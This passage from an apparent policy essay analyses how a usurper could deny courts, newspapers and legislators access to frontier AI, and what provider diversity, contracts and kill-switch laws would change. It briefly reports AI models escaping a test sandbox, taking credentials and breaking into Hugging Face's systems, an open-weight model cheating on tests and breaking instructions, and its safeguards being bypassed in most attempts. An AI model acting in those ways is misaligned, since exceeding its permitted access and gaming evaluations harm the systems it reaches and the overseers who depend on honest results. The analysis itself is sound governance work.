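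The usurper could also block only the AI companies and leave the banks and his own ministries online. Egypt's treatment of the stock exchange and Turkey's slowing of chosen websites were both selective in this way. But many Turks were used to getting round such blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the sites a person visits by sending traffic through another computer, and Erdoğan's opponents had more practice at this than his supporters. A selective block on AI would probably work best against defenders who had never needed to get round one. A VPN doesn't work without an internet connection, so a complete shutdown would stop VPN users too, but it would also do the usurper more harm than a selective block and alarm everyone.

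The network is a more useful chokepoint in a country with few international cables and a handful of operators that obey the government. The United States has thousands of separate networks, and the data centres that serve American defenders are mostly on American soil, so closing the border would not cut the defenders off from them. A usurper in Washington would find it easier to go to the four developers.

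### What people can and cannot improvise

Communications have been hard to suppress because people find substitutes, such as mosque loudspeakers in Turkey and word of mouth in Egypt, and because a single working channel can serve millions. Luttwak notes that police and armed forces also often have their own networks. Ghana's police had 63 fixed radio stations in 1967, independent of the public telephone system.

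Past shutdowns failed largely because people could replace what they had lost. Defenders can't replace a frontier model this way, because they can't download its weights or train an equally capable model in time. Once a usurper cuts off access, a court has only the model it installed beforehand, if any. The failure of past shutdowns is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

Because a model's answers are usually text, defenders who lost their connection to it could have a colleague abroad ask it questions and read them the replies over an ordinary telephone or a satellite link. That might be enough to get advice on a two-page decree, but it would be far too slow for searching a ministry's network for intruders, and it would fail if the telephones were dead too.

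Distance also helps defenders because a usurper outside the United States who cuts the cables still doesn't control the AI companies, so he cannot read their records or tell them whom to serve. The generals in Algiers were in a similar position when they held the local radio while de Gaulle spoke from Paris. Once a connection reopens, the defenders' accounts should work again unless Washington or the provider has decided to block them.

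## How much would defenders lose, and what would a cut-off cost the usurper?

The damage from a cut-off depends on what defenders have already done with their models and what they can still run afterwards. Some benefits outlast access to the service. If a newspaper has used a model to search a leaked archive and published the story, people can still read it after the newspaper is cut off.

Other benefits last only as long as the service. After a cut-off, a court loses the model that monitored its network for intruders, and a loyal general who used one to compare plans has to compare them without it. The first premise, that defenders' advantage depends on continuing access, is therefore true of monitoring, analysis and planning but mostly false of work already finished.

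Staff who used a model to learn a skill keep that skill after a cut-off, but an office that has let AI read its server logs for years may have nobody left who can read them. A cut-off could leave that office worse off than if it had never had the model.

### The PHP repairs

PHP, a programming language, runs more than 70 per cent of websites by some estimates. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Hackers working for a usurper could have used such flaws against a newspaper or a court.

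The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the more serious flaw back to 2024, when a developer noticed first signs of it while fixing another problem. At the time, nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. Each possible fix risked breaking other software, and the security team, which decided by consensus, worked on it on and off for months.

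The security firm Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026 using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, under a programme that OpenAI funds. Calif reported a working attack on 11 August, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. Google's security company Wiz followed on 24 August after using both GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Fixing the fault then became the top priority for everyone working on security at the foundation.

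Calif took 12 days to find the attack, and the maintainers took another 71 to release the fix. If a usurper had shut down every AI provider on 12 August, the maintainers would already have had the report that made them act. They would have missed later reports of other ways to exploit the fault, and they would have had to check their work without OpenAI's tools. But the repair depended mostly on a few people who knew PHP's internals.

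How much credit the models deserve is debatable. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif, which had used only generally available models, thought its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. The foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year but credits the later reports with revealing the full danger, which gives Calif's view some support.

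The need for human review also limits how fast AI can help. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who read every report and try to reproduce it before judging it. Between July and mid-October, they published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

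A patch protects only those who install it. The security group Cisco Talos estimates that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the patch (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). According to a separate count, at least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions of PHP that the project no longer updates, so a court with one of those versions gained nothing from the audit.

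Publishing a fix can increase the danger for a while, because attackers can study what changed to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave security fixes for Firefox to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox.

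*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had to release fixes for seven more critical flaws in November. One fix was needed because an October repair was incomplete. Each finished repair has a lasting benefit, but keeping a whole system secure requires further repairs, and defenders may again want a frontier model for those.

### Why an early cut-off does the most damage

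An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing matters. Suppose defenders' systems contain 100 serious flaws, and defenders can repair 10 a week with the frontier model or 4 a week with the fallback.

| When the cut-off comes | Time to repair all 100 | Flaws still open after 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 weeks | 0 |
| After 70 repairs | 14.5 weeks | 18 |
| At the start | 25 weeks | 60 |

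A cut-off at the start lengthens the work of repairing 100 flaws from 10 weeks to 25, a delay of 15 weeks. If defenders have already made 70 repairs, the remaining 30 take 7.5 weeks instead of 3, a delay of 4.5 weeks. Each flaw still open at the cut-off adds 1/4 − 1/10 = 0.15 weeks, or about a day. The real difference between the two cases is probably larger, since sensible defenders repair the most dangerous flaws first.

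The PHP case suggests adding two things to the example, a limit on checking and a flow of new flaws. If people can check only 5 repairs a week, the frontier model finishes the job in 20 weeks instead of 10, and a cut-off at the start delays it by 5 weeks instead of 15. If 3 new flaws appear each week and checking has no limit, the frontier model clears the backlog in about 14 weeks and the fallback in 100. A cut-off then does far more harm, because the fallback barely keeps up with the new flaws.

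Defenders who want benefits that outlast a cut-off therefore have to start well before a crisis. If they do, a usurper who waits until the night of the coup to cut off the providers will stop only monitoring, analysis and planning, because most of the repairs will already be in place. To prevent the repairs, he would have to cut off access weeks or months earlier, when his opponents would still have time to question it.

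### How far behind is the fallback?

The best measurements concern hacking, which is only part of what defenders need. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs inside web pages. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code. The leading closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

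In the other test, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, well short of the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which reached step 11.

The assessors called these results preliminary. They ran only a few tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, and their overall score for it has a wide margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The network had no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had planted a route through it. The closed models also ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers face.

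Both tests measure the ability to attack. Finding a flaw to repair takes many of the same skills, but a defender rarely needs a complete attack, and he can give the model his own source code, check what it finds and try again. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts on the simulated network, which loosely suggests a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Repetition helps much less when nobody can check the answer in time, as with the question of which regiment will stay loyal.

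In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated network, so it trailed by four to seven months. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI thought its methods slightly underestimated the open models, and it warned against applying the result to other abilities.

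GLM-5.3 followed in August. Its developer said it had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It reportedly beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one flaw-finding test but did worse than Western models on other security and programming tests.

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview because both could build complete attacks without human help. That would put the gap between open and closed models at about four months. Anthropic sells closed models and may gain from alarm about open ones, but the AI writer Nathan Lambert, who is much less worried about open models, also puts GLM-5.3 at that level.

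Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag than Anthropic does, based on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The estimates probably differ because Anthropic compared one skill, at which GLM-5.3 is unusually good. Six months is a reasonable working estimate for hacking, give or take a few months, and the gap has shown no clear sign of closing since the summer.

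A lag of a few months can matter little for one task and be decisive for another. On 1 December AISI published results from its hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than the earlier one and no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models got through in every completed run, with safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's best models in the summer, never did. Defenders testing whether a skilled intruder could get through a well-protected ministry network might therefore find a route with the newer models that they would miss with the older one.

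The reliability of open-weight models is a separate concern. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from mistakes much better than earlier open-weight models, although it solved nothing in the hardest set. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular later tested GLM-5.3, which completed attacks with several stages but broke its instructions in other tests. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Kimi K3's developer also warns that it may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. An official who switches to such a model during a crisis would have to check its work more closely, with little time to do so.

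The fallback's one advantage in security work is that it seldom refuses. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. This is a danger, as they say, but it also means that a defender who needs help examining real attack code would probably get an answer.

There seem to be no comparable measurements for reading a decree or planning an emergency session of parliament. The drop may well be smaller for these tasks, since a model several months old can already compare two legal texts competently. But a weaker model might miss a subtle flaw in the decree without the court knowing.

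### When both sides have the same model

Defenders who fall back by six months are not necessarily behind the usurper. The table below uses a six-month lag throughout. The ages of the usurper's own model and his frontier copy are invented.

| Usurper's model | Defenders before the cut-off | Defenders after it |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 6 months ahead | Level |
| His own model, a year behind the frontier | 12 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
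| A frontier copy, one month old | 1 month ahead | 5 months behind |

In the first row the fourth premise holds, but the result is that the two sides have equal models, not that the defenders lose. Equal models can still produce unequal results. Defenders have to close every way in, because an intruder needs only one. The Firefox experiment suggests that whoever attacks first can use a published fix to break in before the other side installs it. The usurper may also have more machines to run his copies on. Defenders, however, know their own systems and can change them, disconnect them or go back to paper.

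Lambert argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that equal access through open models helps to balance attack and defence. A few weeks earlier, he had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, since little had changed after GLM-5.3's release. The PHP flaws and a run of other serious disclosures followed. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and he now expects an expensive period of repair.

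His evidence concerns criminals and software companies, which have had months to adjust to each other's tools. In a coup, the defenders would need the open-weight model installed and working on the first night. If they had planned to download it but had not yet done so, the table's "level" would be wrong during the decisive hours.

Closing the providers is worth most to the usurper in the third row, because it turns his small disadvantage into a lead.

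### What the usurper gives up

A usurper who cuts everyone off from a provider also cuts off his own ministries, the banks he needs and the officers who support him. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, it allowed itself up to six months to stop using Claude. After the June 2026 order switched off Anthropic's two best models, the first exemption went to organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which suggests officials were uncomfortable leaving them without Mythos 5 for even two weeks.

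The usurper would also stop repairs to networks he hopes to govern with, while foreign intelligence services and criminals kept attacking them. Critics of the June order made a similar point. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argued that the order handicapped network defenders without stopping attackers, who could turn to Chinese models outside American control. Anthropic had shown the research behind the order to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who concluded that "the Fable 5 export controls harm US cybersecurity".

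Economic damage is harder to judge. The June order gives only a lower limit, because it removed models that had been on sale for three days and left every rival running. Closing all the leading developers would interrupt programming, customer service and office work across the country at once. But if the usurper left other cloud services running, banks' payment systems and most websites would keep working, so the damage would be much smaller than from bombing data centres or cutting off the internet.

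A cut-off also gives defenders early warning. The press reported the June story within about seven hours, and outside experts were soon questioning the government's reasons. Officers who shut down the providers as their tanks enter the capital reveal little, because the tanks already show that a coup is under way. A president who does it ten weeks before a takeover, to stop repairs, gives courts and legislators that time to investigate, move their work to other models and prepare for worse. In the worked example, the cut-off keeps 60 flaws open, but he might not think that worth the warning it gives unless he can cite a believable security threat.

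The evidence on whether a provider's staff would resist is mixed. Anthropic's employees carried out the June order although the company thought it mistaken. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court against the Pentagon, but signing a legal brief is easier than refusing an instruction. Staff would have stronger grounds to refuse an order from a usurper who had just suspended the legislature, but they might also be more afraid of him.

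Foreign governments would also notice a cut-off. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, called the June order "an effective advertisement" for countries to develop their own AI or find other partners. It worried that any future administration could use the same tool against a company it found inconvenient. Rostoum also thought allied governments would remember how suddenly Washington could cut them off.

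These costs are real, but they build slowly. A country that decides to build its own models will not have a good one two months later. The costs also fall mainly on American AI companies and future presidents. A usurper who expects to win or lose within days has little reason to care about export sales in three years.

The government lifted the June controls after 18 days. Rostoum says criticism came before the retreat, while the Commerce Secretary said officials had used the time to check the model, and the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Even if criticism was the main reason, 18 days is long enough for a usurper to win a military coup. He could also restore service after the first night, when the officers have chosen sides. A short cut-off would do much less economic damage than a long one, because most of the damage grows with each day, and the usurper may gain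 his advantage in the first few hours.

### Selective denial, and a usurper with his own model

The usurper can avoid many of these problems by cutting off only some customers. If ministries, banks and friendly companies keep their service while a few courts, newspapers and opposition parties lose it, the economy is hardly affected. The June controls became selective within two weeks.

Users can get around selective denial. The R Street Institute pointed out that a customer could open an ordinary account with little more than an email address, and that the June order did not stop an American from passing a model's answers to a foreigner. A clerk at a blocked court could ask a cousin at a bank to put a question to the model. That would work for a question about a decree, but not for monitoring the court's network, which needs a permanent connection and an account that can see the court's data.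 Selective denial would therefore damage live monitoring more than occasional legal advice. Developers could prevent some of these workarounds by checking customers' identities more strictly, as Anthropic has since given itself the right to do.

A selective cut-off also demands more from the provider. One instruction can switch a model off for everyone, but employees who maintain a list of blocked customers can see who is on it. If the list consists of judges and journalists, a cover story about dangerous software becomes hard to believe, and any employee with a copy could leak it to the press. A usurper would need either staff who support him or a neutral-sounding category to block, such as customers who have not passed a new security check.

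A usurper with his own model can tolerate a broader cut-off, because his military planners and hackers don't need the providers. The cut-off would still harm him politically and economically, because his ministries and the rest of the economy would lose their models.

The usurper's copy of the model would also become outdated. If open-weight models stay about six months behind the frontier, defenders who can still download new releases should catch up with his copy in roughly half a year. That is too slow to help a legislature under siege, but in an executive coup that takes years, he would need the developers' next model, and a developer that he had closed or driven abroad could not give him one.

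## Would more providers, or better protected ones, solve the problem?

Forethought advises governments to buy AI from several independent providers. This would protect defenders more if the providers failed separately than if they all failed together.

Suppose a court has working accounts with *n* providers. During a seizure of power, each provider stops serving the court with probability *p* for reasons that affect it alone, such as a raid on its offices or an executive who gives in to a threat. With probability *c*, a common cause stops all of them at once. The court loses everything if the common cause occurs, or if it does not occur but every provider fails separately:

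chance of losing all providers = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

The table uses *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, which are only illustrative values. The formula assumes that the separate failures are independent of one another.

| Court's providers | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18.1% |
| Three | 12.4% |
| Five | 10.2% |
| Three in each of two independent countries | 1.5% |

A second provider halves the risk, but the fourth and fifth together remove only about two percentage points. Adding more cannot bring the risk below 10 per cent, because the common cause stops them all. If the court instead has three providers in each of two countries, and nothing that happens in one country affects the other, it loses everything only if both groups fail, and the chance of that is 0.124 × 0.124, or about 1.5 per cent.

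The formula also gives some idea of which protections are worth most. For a court with three providers, halving *p* lowers the risk from 12.4 to 10.3 per cent, while halving *c* lowers it to 7.6 per cent. For a court with only one provider, halving *p* helps more. Once defenders have a few providers, they gain more from guarding against events that would hit all of them than from protecting each provider separately.

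Only accounts that work when they are needed count towards *n*. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations that use AI for critical security work to test regularly whether they can switch to their backup. If a court has never tried its second provider and the switch works only half the time, its risk with two providers is about 28 per cent instead of 18 per cent.

### What the providers have in common

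A government with authority over all the providers is the most dangerous common cause. The leading American developers all have to obey export law, so a president could write to each of them. If the letters had an even chance of stopping them all, *c* would be at least 0.5. A court with three American providers would then have a 51 per cent chance of losing all three, and adding more American providers would hardly reduce it. Officers who had just seized the capital would have no such authority, so *c* would probably be smaller for them.

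Competing developers may rent machines from the same cloud company. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) argues that competition authorities must therefore examine the whole supply chain, not just count the model providers that customers see. A cloud owner can, for example, reserve scarce chips for itself. Marciniak is worried about market power, but a usurper could use the same dependence to reach several developers through one cloud company.

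Providers also share chip suppliers and networks. Halting chip deliveries would take effect too slowly to matter in a short coup, but a network shutdown is probably the largest part of *c* in many countries.

### A supplier in a second country

Woodward and Rogoyski write mainly for countries without their own frontier developer. They advise organisations there to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, with an open-weight model as a further backup. They also suggest asking for contracts that require notice before a withdrawal and help with switching suppliers. An organisation that had done all this would still have had AI after a withdrawal like the one in June, though it would have been weaker.

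Woodward and Rogoyski find that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier capability, so at the frontier "different producing countries" means those two. A court in Brazil could add a Chinese service to its American one to protect itself against a letter from Washington. But a company under Chinese jurisdiction would then handle some of the court's questions, and the Chinese government could impose export controls too.

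An American court could hardly turn to Chinese AI services. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and member companies to defend open-weight models. Even so, the association accepted that government systems might need stricter rules for models that a company in an adversary's jurisdiction controls or runs remotely, Woodward and Rogoyski report. A usurper in Washington could therefore ban Chinese services on grounds that many of his opponents accept.

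The 1.5 per cent in the table is also too optimistic because it leaves out the chance that a network shutdown at home cuts the court off from both countries. If that chance is 5 per cent, the court's risk of losing everything rises to 6.5 per cent, which is still about half the risk with three providers in one country.

Building data centres at home reduces a country's foreign dependence less than it seems to. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Sovereign AI Index, which found that about 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds its own data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies often still needs American chips. Such a country would be safer from a sudden cut-off by a cloud company, but not from a long dispute with the US government.

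### The Pentagon's rule on suppliers

The US government has adopted similar advice for its security agencies. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He told the military and intelligence agencies to use AI from diverse suppliers and gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the best models from several companies.

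The agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is sensible for an army that might otherwise lose a system mid-mission. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States is taking the same precautions they recommend to the countries that depend on it.

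The memorandum covers only the executive branch's security agencies. Courts, legislators and newspapers would still have ordinary accounts that a provider can close. If a president or general turned against the constitution, the rule would give them several models as hard to switch off as the Pentagon's copies of Claude. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and censorship and makes commanders responsible for obeying the law, but it relies on the executive branch to enforce those limits on itself.

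The memorandum also requires agency heads, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, including their work as subcontractors. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year at a time. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) lists this requirement among its main warnings to AI providers. An agency with four suppliers can end a contract more easily than an agency with one, because it can replace any company that refuses a demand. Having several suppliers therefore protects an agency against any one developer, but it may also make each developer easier for the agency to pressure.

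### Promises between governments

Woodward and Rogoyski want countries without frontier developers to negotiate guaranteed access, much as governments already do for energy and defence supplies. Under their proposal, the United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies beforehand, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it broke its promise. Countries could bargain with what they have, as the Netherlands could with ASML's chipmaking machines.

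The history of satellite navigation suggests that such promises would not fully reassure anyone. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny service in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, even though many European countries were close American allies.

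Guarantees may also come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export terms and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a closer AI partnership.

A guarantee between governments has a further weakness in a coup, because the usurper may become the government. If generals seized the capital of an allied country, the ministries they controlled would hold the contracts and the accounts. A guarantee would help defenders more if it named the courts and the legislature as customers and allowed the provider to keep serving them even if the executive told it to stop. Few governments would want to sign such a guarantee. A guarantee from Washington would also give defenders little protection against a usurper in power there.

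### More places for a usurper to ask

More providers also give a usurper more chances to find one that will help him. Suppose each developer has a 10 per cent chance of helping, because its safeguards fail or because someone inside agrees. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one helps him is 27 per cent with three developers and 47 per cent with six. Help from a single developer is enough for him, even though he would have to close them all to leave defenders with nothing.

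Adding clouds that run the same model increases this danger less than adding developers does, because the model has the same training to refuse on every cloud. It also adds less protection, as the June shutdown showed.

More providers are still probably better for defenders on balance. A usurper who wins over one developer of six gains a frontier model, but his opponents may keep the other five. If there is only one developer and he wins it over, he has the best model and his opponents have none. The balance is less favorable to defenders if the new developers are careless, because each gives him a good chance of help while adding only one more company he has to shut down.

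### Approval by several people

Companies could make themselves harder to capture by requiring several people to approve any decision to withdraw service from a large group of customers. If three people must agree, and each would independently give in to a usurper with probability 0.3, the chance that all three give in is 2.7 per cent. The same rule could cover requests to switch off record-keeping or to give one customer a version of a model without its usual restrictions.

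The calculation has the same weakness as the one for providers. Three approvers who report to one chief executive may all do as he says. Three lawyers who accept a government letter as valid will all approve it, so requiring several approvals would probably have made no difference in June. Such a rule works best against a single corrupt insider or a threat to one employee, and worst against an order that looks lawful.

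Requiring several approvals can also be dangerous when a model must be stopped at once. A company could let one engineer pause a model for a few hours but require several people to approve a longer shutdown. A corrupt insider could then still disable the model for a few hours, but not for the days or weeks that a usurper in a slow contest needs.

Staff are more likely to refuse an improper order if they know they will not be fired or prosecuted for it. A law could protect employees who refuse an order that lacks the required signatures, and those who report one to a court or legislators. Such protection would be most useful before a crisis, while the courts that would enforce it are still working. Rep. Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill as introduced mentions no such protection.

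### Observers inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access much like its employees have. Anthropic compared them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

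OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements it made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Outside assessors could notice some kinds of capture that customers cannot see. An assessor with access to training records might find signs that someone had given a model a secret loyalty, and one with access to the company's internal messages might learn that officials were pressing it to drop certain customers. Executives also have a reason not to attempt capture if they know an outsider may discover it.

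Outside assessors such as METR cannot stop a company from cutting off defenders' access. They study whether models are safe, and decisions about who may have an account could easily fall outside the agreed scope. They have no authority to reverse a decision, and writing a report takes far longer than carrying out an order. A usurper who controlled the company could also dismiss them. METR can only publish its findings, unlike bank examiners, who are backed by a regulator that can punish the bank.

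The small number of assessors is a weakness too. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a government that threatened METR could weaken the scrutiny of both companies.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants a law requiring every company to accept truly independent monitors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report a similar push from the White House, where a body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

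If auditors report only to the executive branch, a usurper in the presidency could suppress their findings. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would spread information more widely by letting state attorneys general sign up to receive reports of serious incidents. It would also create a public register of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their owners, at least to the Commerce Department. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes this, along with a yearly check on whether auditors remain independent of the AI industry. Knowing who owns each developer could help people notice if someone were quietly buying control of several.

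### The case for a power to block models

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment during a test with reduced safeguards. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Woodward and Rogoyski object to the headlines about rogue AI because the models were pursuing the task OpenAI had given them, and people at the company had failed to contain them.

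That same week, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The government could order developers to use that ability (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

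The safety case for such a power is strong. If a model is breaking into other companies or helping someone make a biological weapon, people could die before a trial takes place. The developer may be slow to act because it loses money when it withdraws a product. Even Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, although Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism, as Rozenshtein notes.

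A usurper who was or became president would have that power. The switches would already be built and tested, the companies would have practised using them, and the law would require the companies to obey.

Three larger proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and Hashim and colleagues compare them. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

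- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act would do the most for safety. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would provide due process and limit emergency powers to serious and immediate dangers. But the Commerce Secretary would receive those powers almost at once, while most of the act's other measures would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues worry that AI will advance too far in the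 meantime. The order is also a problem for defenders, because the Secretary could halt models well before most of the rules around that power took effect.

Government evaluators inside the companies could see a developer's executives misusing a model, which METR might not be allowed to investigate. But if the usurper were the president, he would have his own officials in every developer's offices, with expert knowledge of its systems.

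### What the FRONTIER Act would have changed in June

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public design for an emergency power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model or restrict its use after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Help with a cyber weapon would count only if it were not otherwise publicly available.

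Anthropic could have answered such a finding directly with its tests, which found that weaker public models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. The developer could also ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

Even so, the act might not have kept Fable 5 available. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary judgement, and could skip the usual notice and chance to fix the problem if the danger was too close to allow them. That order could last 45 days, while the June shutdown lasted 18. Time limits this long could restrain a president only during a slow executive coup.

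The developer would have the right to a hearing, so a newspaper that had lost access to its model would depend on the company to fight on its behalf. In June, Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than fight.

The act would make this the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Its careful procedures would do little good if a president could still use an older law without them. But the June letter was based on export law and fears about foreign intelligence services, so even under the act an official could probably have given those reasons again.

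### Would a usurper gain from a clearer law?

Rasser argues that people who fear political misuse of a new agency should fear the present system more. The government already has a switch, which it used in June with no independent check and no public record. On this view, a law would limit a power that a usurper already has, rather than give him a new one.

This is right as long as the new law replaces the old powers. If it only adds to them, the usurper can choose whichever is easiest to use. A clear law could also make his orders harder to refuse. The June order's doubtful legal basis gave companies an argument for refusing, had they wanted one. They would have a weaker argument against an order under a law Congress had passed for this purpose, and a president could quickly have his Commerce Secretary write the necessary finding.

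But with a clear law, a company's lawyers would also know what a valid order must contain. On the first night of a coup, they would have good grounds to refuse an order that lacked a written finding or came from someone with no authority to sign it. That would help more against mutinous officers than against a president whose officials obey him.

### Designs that could serve both purposes

Rasser would give the power to judge models to an agency with its own funding and leaders who serve fixed, staggered terms. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check the specific claim against what it already knew about the model. It could order temporary restrictions only after that check, and it would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

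The 72-hour delay is the best feature of this design for defenders. A president could not lawfully shut down a model on the night he suspended the legislature, and three days may be enough for officers and officials to choose sides. The delay is also the design's greatest drawback for safety, because a model that is helping someone build a weapon would stay in service while the agency checked. Rasser's agency would also need far more people than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on which he would build it and which has about 30 staff.

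Another way to protect access is to make it the default when officials do nothing. A FRONTIER order expires unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, so a usurper must keep renewing it to keep a model unavailable. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, the usurper could withhold every new model from the public just by not answering applications.

A plan OpenAI proposed in June gives the most weight to access. The government would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model if its evaluation was late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of such a requirement is limited by the evaluators' capacity to keep up. A usurper would gain very little power from this plan, but it would also do little to stop a reckless company.

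Critics saw the same weakness in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to legislators and that Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Someone who mainly fears a usurper in the White House might welcome that, but someone who expects the next model to be able to cause a catastrophe would not. They disagree mainly about which danger is more likely in the next few years.

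The law could reduce the conflict by setting different rules for different kinds of order. When a model escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did, the government may need to stop the test immediately, and doing so doesn't deprive a court or a newspaper of a model it relies on. Withdrawing a model that defenders use every day harms them more than blocking a new release, so the law could require more evidence, more signatures and a judge's approval within days for a withdrawal. Rasser's scale of remedies would also help, because the government would have to consider a repair, closer monitoring or narrower access before it withdrew a model.

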